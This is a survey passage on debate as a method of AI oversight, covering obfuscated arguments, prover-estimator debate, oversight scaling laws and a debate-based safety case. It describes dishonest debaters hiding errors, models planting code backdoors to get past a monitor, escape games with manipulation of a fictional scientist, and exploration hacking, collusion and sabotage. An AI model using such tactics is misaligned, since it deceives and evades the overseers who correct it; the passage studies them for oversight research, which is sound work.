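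*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a program. A second model reviews the change and claims that one function returns the wrong value for one input. The first model defends the function by tracing through it line by line. The reviewer disputes a single line, which calls a library function. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up a version number.

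Recursive debate uses the same kind of tree as amplification but follows only one branch. If the tree has 625 claims at the bottom, the debate reaches one of them, and the verdict on that claim is informative about the other 624 only if the critic chose the branch well.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, to work out which problems a judge could decide with the help of debate. They modeled the judge as a computer whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. Without a debate, such a judge can handle problems in NP, where a correct "yes" comes with a proof short enough to check. Debate lets it handle any problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

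For instance, suppose Alice claims to know the result of a calculation with about a billion steps. She states what the computer's memory contained halfway through. If her result is wrong, at least one half of the calculation must contain an error, and Bob picks a half that does. Alice then states the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 30 rounds, one step remains, and the judge can check it.

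The result assumes perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob has to know which half contains the error, and he may only be able to find out by doing the whole calculation himself.

### Human debates about physics

In 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tested debate with human debaters and judges (*Writeup*). They used short but confusing questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

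The team began with free-form debates, which did not work reliably even when capable judges spent about an hour on each. The dishonest debater could avoid a question by pretending not to understand it, then ask another question to change the subject. The team therefore introduced a fixed structure:

1. Both debaters argue at the same time, using two to four short claims.
2. Each debater objects to parts of the other's argument.
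3. Each debater accepts or challenges the objections to their own argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round.
5. The judge decides who won the last round, and that debater wins the whole debate.

Dishonest debaters could still exploit these rules, so the team kept changing them. *Debate update* (2020), on the team's later work, describes several of the changes:

| Dishonest tactic | Rule change |
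|---|---|
| Using a vague phrase in two senses | The opponent can cross-examine an earlier copy of the debater |
| Making true claims that are misleading together | Debaters can also argue about whether the claims support the answer |
| Returning to the same question forever | Choosing where the debate goes next costs points |
| Claiming 99.99% certainty when 98% is right | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, not for wins |

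Cross-examination is the most interesting of these. A dishonest debater might claim that there are five prime numbers up to 10, because three are no greater than 5 and two are between 5 and 10. There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The second count is right only if "between" includes 5, but then the debater has counted 5 twice. The debater can say that 5 is included if the opponent attacks the second count, and that it isn't if the opponent attacks the addition.

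Under cross-examination, the opponent asks the question of a copy of the debater, taken from the moment the debater made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part the opponent will attack, so it can't choose the meaning that protects that part. Whichever meaning it gives, the opponent can attack the part that this meaning makes false. In theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

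Nobody can copy a person, so the team proposed going back to the earlier round whenever an answer surprised the opponent. This required some good faith from both sides. The experiments are good evidence that these tactics exist, but they were small and the team was looking for ways to break debate, so the results don't show how often the tactics would succeed.

### An error nobody can find

Barnes found a harder problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that one pipe squirts farther. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but could not say where.

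Barnes and Christiano use the term "obfuscated argument" for a long argument containing an error that neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

Suppose Alice gives a judge a 100-step argument that a bridge design is safe, and Bob argues that it isn't. Exactly one step is wrong, but neither debater knows which. Both have seen enough designs to know that this one will fail, but they can't explain their intuition to the judge. Checking a step takes a day, and Bob has time to challenge only one, so he picks it at random. In 99 debates out of 100, he picks a sound step and the judge sides with Alice.

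Now suppose Alice defends a safe bridge with another 100-step argument, in which every step is sound. A dishonest Bob can say what the honest Bob said, that there is a mistake somewhere but he can't find it. The judge checks one step and finds nothing wrong, as in nearly all debates about the unsafe bridge.

If Bob has to find the error to win, Alice wins 99% of the time with the unsafe bridge. If Bob can win by saying that an error must exist, Alice always loses, even with the safe bridge. The judge could check more steps, but would have to check 90 of the 100 to have a 90% chance of finding a single error.

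A dishonest debater can deliberately hide one error in a long argument. Barnes and Christiano describe a way to do this in formal logic. To argue for a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but the opponent doesn't know which. The debater can then split each claim in two in a similar way, and still only one claim overall is false. After seven rounds of splitting, there are 128 claims, each equally likely to be the false one.

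Factoring large numbers is another example. A quick test can show that a 600-digit number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly. Alice can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and claim that each range contains none. Bob knows she is wrong but can't say which range contains a factor. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work, because Bob could explain to the judge that factors are hard to find, so his failure to find one means little. In the physics debates, honest and dishonest arguments were much harder to tell apart.

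An argument that fails only if many of its steps are wrong is much easier to check. If 20 of the 100 steps have to be wrong before the conclusion fails, then when the conclusion is false, checking five steps at random will find a wrong one at least 68% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may only be reliable for arguments that are robust in this way, or short enough to check thoroughly. They expect many important decisions to depend on arguments that are neither. Amplification may have the same problem, because a decomposition can include questions that the model can't answer.

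### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which drops the recursion. Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge, and Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong. The judge then checks that step.

This method prevents obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out her argument in full. To claim that a 600-digit number is prime because it has no factors, she would have to write out every division, which is impossible. If she can write out the whole argument, a debater with similar computing power can go through it and find the error. According to the post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the number of human judgments can stay constant however much computation the problem takes. The honest debater needs at most a logarithmic factor more computation than solving the problem takes.

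But a model may reach an answer by a short route even when the argument a person could judge is enormous. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the requirement to documenting every piece of a program so thoroughly that the documentation already contains an answer to any objection a reviewer might raise. Recursive debate was attractive because it avoided this work.

### Putting a probability on each step

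Prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper, brings back the recursion but no longer requires Bob to find the error. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
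4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. The debate moves to that subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
6. At the last level, human judgment settles whether the subclaim is true.

Apart from a scaling factor, Alice's reward in each round is

*s*(*v* − *p*),

where *p* is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and *s* is 1 if Alice called it too low and −1 if she called it too high. In the last round, *v* is 1 if the human judge accepts the claim and 0 otherwise. In earlier rounds, the program draws a set of true and false subclaims according to Bob's new probabilities, and *v* records whether the claim follows from them. Alice therefore earns a reward for spotting that Bob's estimates are inconsistent. Bob receives the opposite of her reward.

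In the debate about the unsafe bridge, Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each step has a 99% chance of being right. Suppose that Alice picks a step and calls 99% too low. If the step is sound, she gains 0.01. If it is the faulty one, she loses 0.99. Her average gain is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0,

so she can't profit from an error that she can't locate either.

If Bob says the same about the safe bridge, Alice gains 0.01 every time. Honesty has only a slight advantage, because Bob can cast doubt on the whole argument by doubting each step a little. To give honest provers a useful advantage, the protocol needs arguments that small doubts can't overturn, a property Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

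For the safe bridge, ρ is 100, since a 1% doubt about each of 100 essential steps can add up to certainty that one is wrong. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most published studies support it, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority, so ρ is 4. Rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round. As a result, if Bob lies early and tells the truth later, Alice gains more when his estimates change than she lost earlier.

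Training needs on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> debates to get a useful signal, where *d* is the number of rounds. The computation that the proof allows Bob also grows with 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, so Alice can use only a few per round.

An honest Bob can defeat a dishonest Alice on average even when her argument is unstable. The protocol is therefore cautious. It rejects delicate arguments whether they are true or false, because it can't tell them apart. This rules out many mathematical proofs, where one bad step ruins everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a language that software can check, such as Lean, and debate the rest. (An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version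 corrects this.)

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob either wins by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or picks a random subclaim to debate further. Suppose Alice falsely claims that most of 99 papers support her, and counts 66 as supportive. At least a quarter of those 66 must be wrong or unsupportive, so Bob has at least a 25% chance of picking one that is. If she counts only 50, Bob may have to check all 50 to find an error, so he can object that her argument is too sensitive.

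With five levels of this kind, Bob would need on the order of 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 debates to catch a lie, even though the whole tree has 99<sup>5</sup> claims at the bottom, or about 9.5 billion. The new protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. It makes honesty the best strategy on every question, regardless of what the opponent does, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees honest answers only on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy there depends on Alice's.

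The paper also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that it can request judgments but uses no information about how people reach them. For the bridge, finding the single error therefore takes a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of steps. Better debate rules alone can't fix this, so any substantial improvement would have to use some known structure in human judgments.

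### How much the judge has to read

These limits come from the debaters' difficulty in finding errors, while the judge may have very little to do. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work as the number of bits, or yes-or-no values, that the judge has to read. It proves that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, it is around 20.

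The proof uses a version of cross-examination. After the debate, Alice writes out every intermediate result of the calculation that the judge would have used to reach a verdict. Bob points to one result that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which result Bob chose, then checks that result against its two inputs. For a calculation with *s* steps, this takes

log<sub>2</sub> *s* + 3

bits, or about 10 if there are 100 steps. A human judge reading arguments in words would have to read more than this, since understanding one step can take several sentences.

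The proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob can always find the faulty step, unlike in the example of the unsafe bridge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge's work would stay this small with realistic debaters.

### Whether debaters can learn to play

A protocol can reward honesty and still fail if training never finds the honest strategy. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues study this problem in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), using a mathematical model in which debaters answer a series of questions. The debaters know only a set of possible ways the judge might decide. They see the judge's verdict after each debate but never the correct answer. A mistake in this model is a wrong answer from the proposer.

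Lechner and colleagues found problems that debaters can't learn if they compete, but can learn with a fixed number of mistakes if they cooperate. Cooperating debaters choose arguments that reveal the most about how the judge decides. The cooperative result assumes that both debaters want to find the correct answer, which a supervisor can't take for granted.

Lechner and colleagues also show that a few wrong verdicts from the judge can cause many more mistakes by the learner. On some problems, the best possible learner makes *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of *dk* mistakes if *k* of the judge's verdicts are wrong. If *d* is 10, five wrong verdicts could lead to about 50 mistakes, up to a constant factor. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label for each question, the best methods are eventually wrong about as often as the labels are. Lechner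 and colleagues chose their examples to prove that wrong verdicts can have this large an effect, so real tasks may be less sensitive to them.

### What an experiment would need

The newer protocols do not seem to have been tested directly with language models. The prover-estimator and query papers both list such experiments as open problems. Whether the protocols work matters in practice because a plan by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for arguing that a debate-trained system is safe depends on a solution to obfuscated arguments.

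Few existing experiments test arguments that are too long to check. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), early work concentrated on QuALITY, where an honest debater can search a short story for evidence. In the mathematics and programming experiments, the critic could usually read the whole solution. A dishonest debater has little opportunity to hide an error in two or three turns on such a short problem, so good results in these debates are weak evidence that debate can handle long arguments.

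A better experiment could use programs too large for either debater to read in the time allowed. The experimenters would plant a single bug in each of half the programs. Both debaters would know from a failed test that a program has a bug, but not where it is, and the judge wouldn't see the test result. Alice would have to defend every program as correct and could split her argument however she liked. The experimenters would also need to train her to win.

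The experimenters should count correct programs rejected as well as faulty programs accepted, since a protocol that rejects every long argument would never accept a faulty program. They should also vary the length of the programs while keeping the debaters' computing budget fixed. If obfuscation is the problem, ordinary recursive debate should accept more faulty programs as the programs get longer.

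For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest getting Bob's probabilities either by sampling his answer several times or by using the probabilities the model gives to "true" and "false". They also recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy. The experiment should include questions where one error overturns the conclusion and others where it rests on many independent pieces of evidence. If the theory is right, honest provers should win much more often on the second kind.

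## Measuring whether oversight keeps up with stronger models

Researchers use the word "scaling" for four different claims. One is that debate works on long programs as well as on short ones, and another is that it still informs a judge once models train against that judge. Debate could fail in either case. The other two claims need separate experiments.

### Four claims about scaling

| Claim | What to vary | What to hold fixed | Result that would count against debate |
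|---|---|---|---|
| Better debaters help the judge | The debaters' ability | Judge and questions | The judge becomes less accurate as the debaters improve |
| Debate works across a wider gap | The judge's ability, downwards | Debaters and questions | Weaker judges do no better with debate than without it |
| Debate withstands more optimization | The amount of training, or *N* in best-of-*N* | Starting models, judge and questions | The debaters' rewards rise while their answers get worse |
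| Debate works on longer or harder tasks | Length or difficulty | Debaters, judge and computing budget | Debate's lead over simpler methods disappears as tasks grow |

A single experiment with better debaters and a fixed judge may not test both claims, even though it widens the gap between them. A better honest debater may find clearer evidence, which doesn't show that a less able judge could follow it. Swapping in weaker judges tests this directly. All four experiments also need a baseline such as open consultancy, because harder tasks lower accuracy under any method.

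Most of the evidence concerns better debaters. Khan and colleagues found that better debaters made judges more accurate when the story was hidden from the judges, and Kenton and colleagues found a smaller benefit in 2024. Results with weaker judges are mixed, and the smallest judge Elasky and colleagues tested gained nothing on programming problems. The 2026 training studies tested more optimization, but only on mathematics. Task length has received the least attention. Michael and colleagues warned that on some questions both sides' best arguments may be too complex for the judge, so the debate ends in a stalemate.

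### Rating the overseer and the overseen

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on the ability of both sides. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which is usually the weaker model, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat it. About 15 models played both roles against one another, and each received an Elo rating for each role. A Guard with rating *E*<sub>G</sub> beats a Houdini with rating *E*<sub>H</sub> with probability

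1 / [1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>].

The team then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability. For general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. They expected a curve with three parts:

*E*(*g*) = *E*<sub>1</sub> if *g* ≤ *g*<sub>1</sub>

*E*(*g*) = *E*<sub>1</sub> + α(*g* − *g*<sub>1</sub>) if *g*<sub>1</sub> < *g* < *g*<sub>2</sub>

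*E*(*g*) = *E*<sub>2</sub> if *g* ≥ *g*<sub>2</sub>

Here *g* is general ability and α is how much skill at the game each extra point of ability adds. Below *g*<sub>1</sub> a model can't play the game, and above *g*<sub>2</sub> more ability doesn't improve its play.

A simple counting game produced this shape. Players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The weakest models wrote programs that played badly, stronger ones did better, and the curve flattened once models found the winning strategy, which is to bring the total to 1, 6, 11 and 16. For the oversight games, Engels and colleagues used a statistical criterion to choose between a curve with flat parts and a straight line.

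| Game | The Guard's task | Guard's skill as ability rises | Houdini's skill as ability rises | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify one secret killer by talking and voting | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault deliberately hidden in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
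| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The last column gives the estimated chance of controlling a model rated 400 Arena points above the first overseer. With that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answer in about 10 of 11 comparisons.

Debate gives almost no protection across this gap. Its estimate of 51.7% is far higher than the estimates for the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would pick the correct side 50% of the time.

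The flat line for debaters is also only partly encouraging. It suggests that better debaters didn't mislead the judge more often, but also that they didn't help. Both debaters count as Houdinis, although one argues for the truth, and Engels and colleagues say they would expect a flat line when two debaters oppose each other. The result comes from questions that invite common misconceptions. The pattern was similar for QuALITY and a set of logic puzzles, but on BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, improving the judge also made little difference.

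### Chains of overseers

The 400-point estimates allow for intermediate overseers, an approach Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one, and so on up to the target. If every step has to succeed, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the target's general rating is Δ<sub>g</sub> above the first overseer's, and its rating as a Houdini is Δ<sub>d</sub> above the overseer's rating as a Guard. If each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles, a chain of *n* equal steps succeeds with probability

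*P*(*n*) = [1 + 10<sup>(Δ<sub>d</sub> − Δ<sub>g</sub> + Δ<sub>g</sub>/*n*)/400</sup>]<sup>−*n*</sup>.

In a game that strongly favors the overseer, with Δ<sub>g</sub> = 1,000 and Δ<sub>d</sub> = 200, a Guard would beat an equally able Houdini 99% of the time. Overseeing the target directly succeeds 24% of the time. Using two steps raises the success rate to 72%, and using six raises it to its maximum of 86%. Beyond six steps the rate falls, because each step is another chance to fail.

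In a game where equally able models are evenly matched and both gaps are 400, direct oversight succeeds 9.1% of the time and a two-step chain only 5.8%. Shorter steps can't help, because even the smallest step succeeds only about half the time. A chain is worth building only if the overseer has an advantage over an equally able opponent.

For the four real games, the team used the slopes it had measured. The best number of steps grew with the gap in every game except Backdoor Code, where two steps were best over a limited range. In a blog post, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the team reports that the chance of success in these games falls to nearly zero at a gap of about 1,000 points.

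### Do the ratings carry over to real oversight?

The models in the study had Arena ratings between 1103 and 1377, a range of 274 points. Even the 400-point estimates therefore depend on extending the fitted lines beyond the data. The calculation also assumes that no game reaches its upper plateau.

In Backdoor Code, Houdini had to change a program so that it passed the usual tests but failed on one chosen input, without the Guard noticing. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard than those of weaker models. The steep slope therefore measures programming ability rather than skill at evading the Guard, and it should flatten when every model can write a working backdoor. However, the backdoors were simpler than real ones and often obvious to people, so future models might learn to hide them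 better.

In Wargames, the two models sent their plans to a third, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. In 12% of the transcripts, the AI tried to manipulate the same fictional scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma. Success depended on what Gemini judged plausible. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that describing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

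The chain calculation also assumes that the overseen model becomes a trusted overseer after each successful step, which none of the games test. But a developer who catches a model planting a backdoor has learned not to trust it, and still has to fix it. If that fix worked 90% of the time at each step, the six-step chain in the example would succeed 46% of the time instead of 86%.

The team wants to give oversight the kind of numerical standard used for aircraft, which in the United States is fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours. Their post suggests that success rates from more realistic games could be used to estimate the risk of losing control of AI. The framework is useful for finding which features of a game favor the overseer, but the current percentages describe single games between prompted models and don't estimate the probability of controlling a real system.

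### Why a rising line can mislead

If judge accuracy rises steadily as debaters get better, the questions may be part of the reason. When a judge already knows most of the answers, its accuracy will be high whatever the debaters do, so the test can't show when they start to fool it. Carro and colleagues compared the judge's answers before and after a debate, which avoids crediting the debate for what the judge already knew. But this comparison can't show how the judge would do on questions beyond its knowledge.

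The judge and debaters may also have learned the same misconception from the same websites in their training data. Most experiments don't reveal this problem because the experimenters always assign a debater to defend the correct answer. If the debaters chose their own answers, both might defend the misconception, and the judge would have no reason to object. Pairing models from different companies should help, though their training data also overlap.

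Newer models may also differ from older ones in ways other than strength. For example, training them to be more honest could make them worse at defending falsehoods. Suppose one generation argues equally well for true and false answers, so the judge is right half the time. If the next generation argues just as well for the truth but 150 Elo points worse for falsehoods, the judge's accuracy rises to 70%, even though debate would work no better against a deceptive model. Experimenters could compare different sizes of one model, or the same model with different amounts of reasoning, and measure skill at honest and dishonest arguments separately.

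The number of models limits what a trend can show. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found a link between a debater's ability and its reward for honesty, but they used only five debaters and one judge, and they say the link guarantees nothing about superhuman systems. Engels and colleagues had many more pairings, but these came from 15 models playing one another, so they still cover only 15 levels of ability, and an unusual model affects every pairing it takes part in.

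A falling trend would still be a clear warning, and a rising one is still better evidence than a single result. A good way to test a trend is to predict the results for a new model before running the experiment, then see whether the prediction holds.

### Letting each generation judge the next

In the post on their training study, Kenton and colleagues say they expect developers to use current models as judges when training the next generation. Debate would then only have to work across the gap between neighboring generations, which is much closer to what researchers already test. This is a good reply to the common criticism that the gaps in these experiments are tiny compared with the gap between a person and a superhuman system. People would write the rules of the debate and audit the results, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too many for them to read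 in time.

This makes small gaps more relevant, but it doesn't resolve the worry about optimization. Kenton and colleagues themselves suspect that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of rewards, however intelligent, unless something prevents it. In their experiments, debate prevented this only when the length of critiques was limited.

Mistakes could also pass from one generation to the next. If the first judge rewards confident writing, the model it trains may favor it too when it becomes the judge. The debate training runs described so far cover one generation each. To test the reply, researchers could train a model through debate, make it the judge for a stronger one, and repeat this several times on problems with known answers, comparing each new judge with one trained on correct answers. If the difference grows with every generation, small gaps are not enough to make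 the process safe.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute drafted one for a debate-trained system in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). Their draft is the most complete account of what would have to be true for debate to make a powerful model safe.

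In an imagined scenario, an AI company uses the model for its own AI research. One copy answers the researchers' questions but can't run code. Another works in an offline data center for, say, 12 hours, doing what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the data center. The model is better than people at this work, but not vastly so.

The argument has four main claims. Training has taught the debaters to play the game about as well as they can. When they play that well, their answers are rarely wrong. Errors stay rare after deployment. And errors that rare can't add up to a disaster. Each claim depends on further premises, and experiments have fully tested none of them:

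| Premise | Relevant experiments so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Good play takes a realistic amount of computation | None; theorists have a proof for prover-estimator debate, under assumptions | Untested |
| Training settles down | Accuracy leveled off in the Gemini runs, but the judge's verdicts worsened in the Qwen3 runs | Partly tested |
| Debaters don't hold back during training | None; Gemini models told to deceive had no goal of resisting training | Untested |
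| Debating one branch gives the answer the whole tree would give | Only short debates, on problems a debater could usually read in full | Untested |
| People judge the final points reliably | Human judges on stories, film reviews, COVID-19 and technology, but not on AI research | Partly tested |
| A model can stand in for those people | GPT-4o with personas matched people's verdicts no better than without them | Partly tested |
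| Small errors in judgment don't change the final answer | None | Untested |
| Further training keeps errors rare after deployment | None | Untested |
| A few errors can't cause serious harm | None with debate | Untested |

The premise about holding back concerns exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. Two debaters might, for example, both avoid mentioning a flaw they would rather hide from people. The game would look finished because neither debater would seem able to improve. UK AISI wants evidence that the debaters have no much better strategies left to try, which would also count against collusion. One idea is to keep training one debater, Bob, while the other, Alice, stays fixed. If Alice's reward barely falls, that is evidence that Alice wasn't holding back. The team says nobody yet knows how to get reliable guarantees of this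 kind.

A commenter on the team's post objected that a complete solution would be almost as hard as aligning the model. Suppose the model knows a password that people could check but would never guess. No ordinary amount of trial and error would get the model to reveal it, so guaranteeing that the model isn't holding back would require making it willing to share whatever it knows. The objection seems right for the strongest version of the guarantee, but a weaker one, limited to strategies that training could plausibly find, might still be useful.

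Even with perfect play, a debate reaches the truth only if the whole tree of arguments leads to it. Some things that experts know from long experience may be impossible to defend step by step. Prover-estimator debate, the version in the safety case, also lacks cross-examination, so a debater could use a word in two senses without being caught.

Human judges may also share biases, such as the misplaced confidence that Recchia and colleagues observed. Another commenter worried that debaters would lead judges into questions unlike any they had considered, where their judgment may fail. UK AISI hopes to design protocols that report uncertainty in such cases. The team admits that if the protocols reported uncertainty on too many important questions, the method couldn't compete with less careful ones.

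### From honest answers to safe behavior

A model that answers honestly in training might behave differently once people rely on it, because it meets unfamiliar tasks or because it may have been faking good behavior to avoid being changed. UK AISI's solution is to keep training the model during deployment, using debates to assess its answers and actions and regularly updating it on the results. The final paper has to pass several debates, and failing any one of them blocks it.

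This makes sense only if no small number of mistakes can do great damage before the next update. Suppose a 12-hour run involves 1,000 actions and sabotaging the research takes at least ten bad ones. If each action is bad with probability 0.1%, independently of the others, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. At 1% it is 54%. The safety case therefore needs a very low error rate and a good estimate of it, while the best debate-trained model in the Gemini study still got about a quarter of its mathematics problems wrong. (Most wrong answers in mathematics are not sabotage, but UK AISI deliberately assumes that every error could be the worst possible one.)

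Assuming independence is also optimistic. An average of 0.1% allows ten bad actions across ten runs, and a scheming model could take all ten in the same run. Resetting the data center makes it harder for different runs to coordinate, but copies of one model might make the same choice without communicating.

Honesty in the safety case means giving correct answers, so an honest model could still cause other kinds of harm. A paper might contain only true statements and still mislead its readers by leaving out a failed experiment. Debating the model's individual actions could catch some of this, though UK AISI thinks a series of harmless-looking choices might still go undetected. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a different problem, where debaters follow the rules and tell the truth but the transcript still reveals information it shouldn't.

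*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases, including UK AISI's draft debate-based case, for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries. Those industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life. A debate-based case would likewise need to address hazards in the data center, such as someone switching off the continued training or the model interfering with it. UK AISI concedes that its draft gives too little detail on whether the deployment rules would hold.

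Where one mistake could be catastrophic, correcting the model afterwards would be too late. UK AISI suggests having the model propose many actions and debating them before it carries any out. That might lower the risk, but an action that exploits a bias in the judge could pass every debate.
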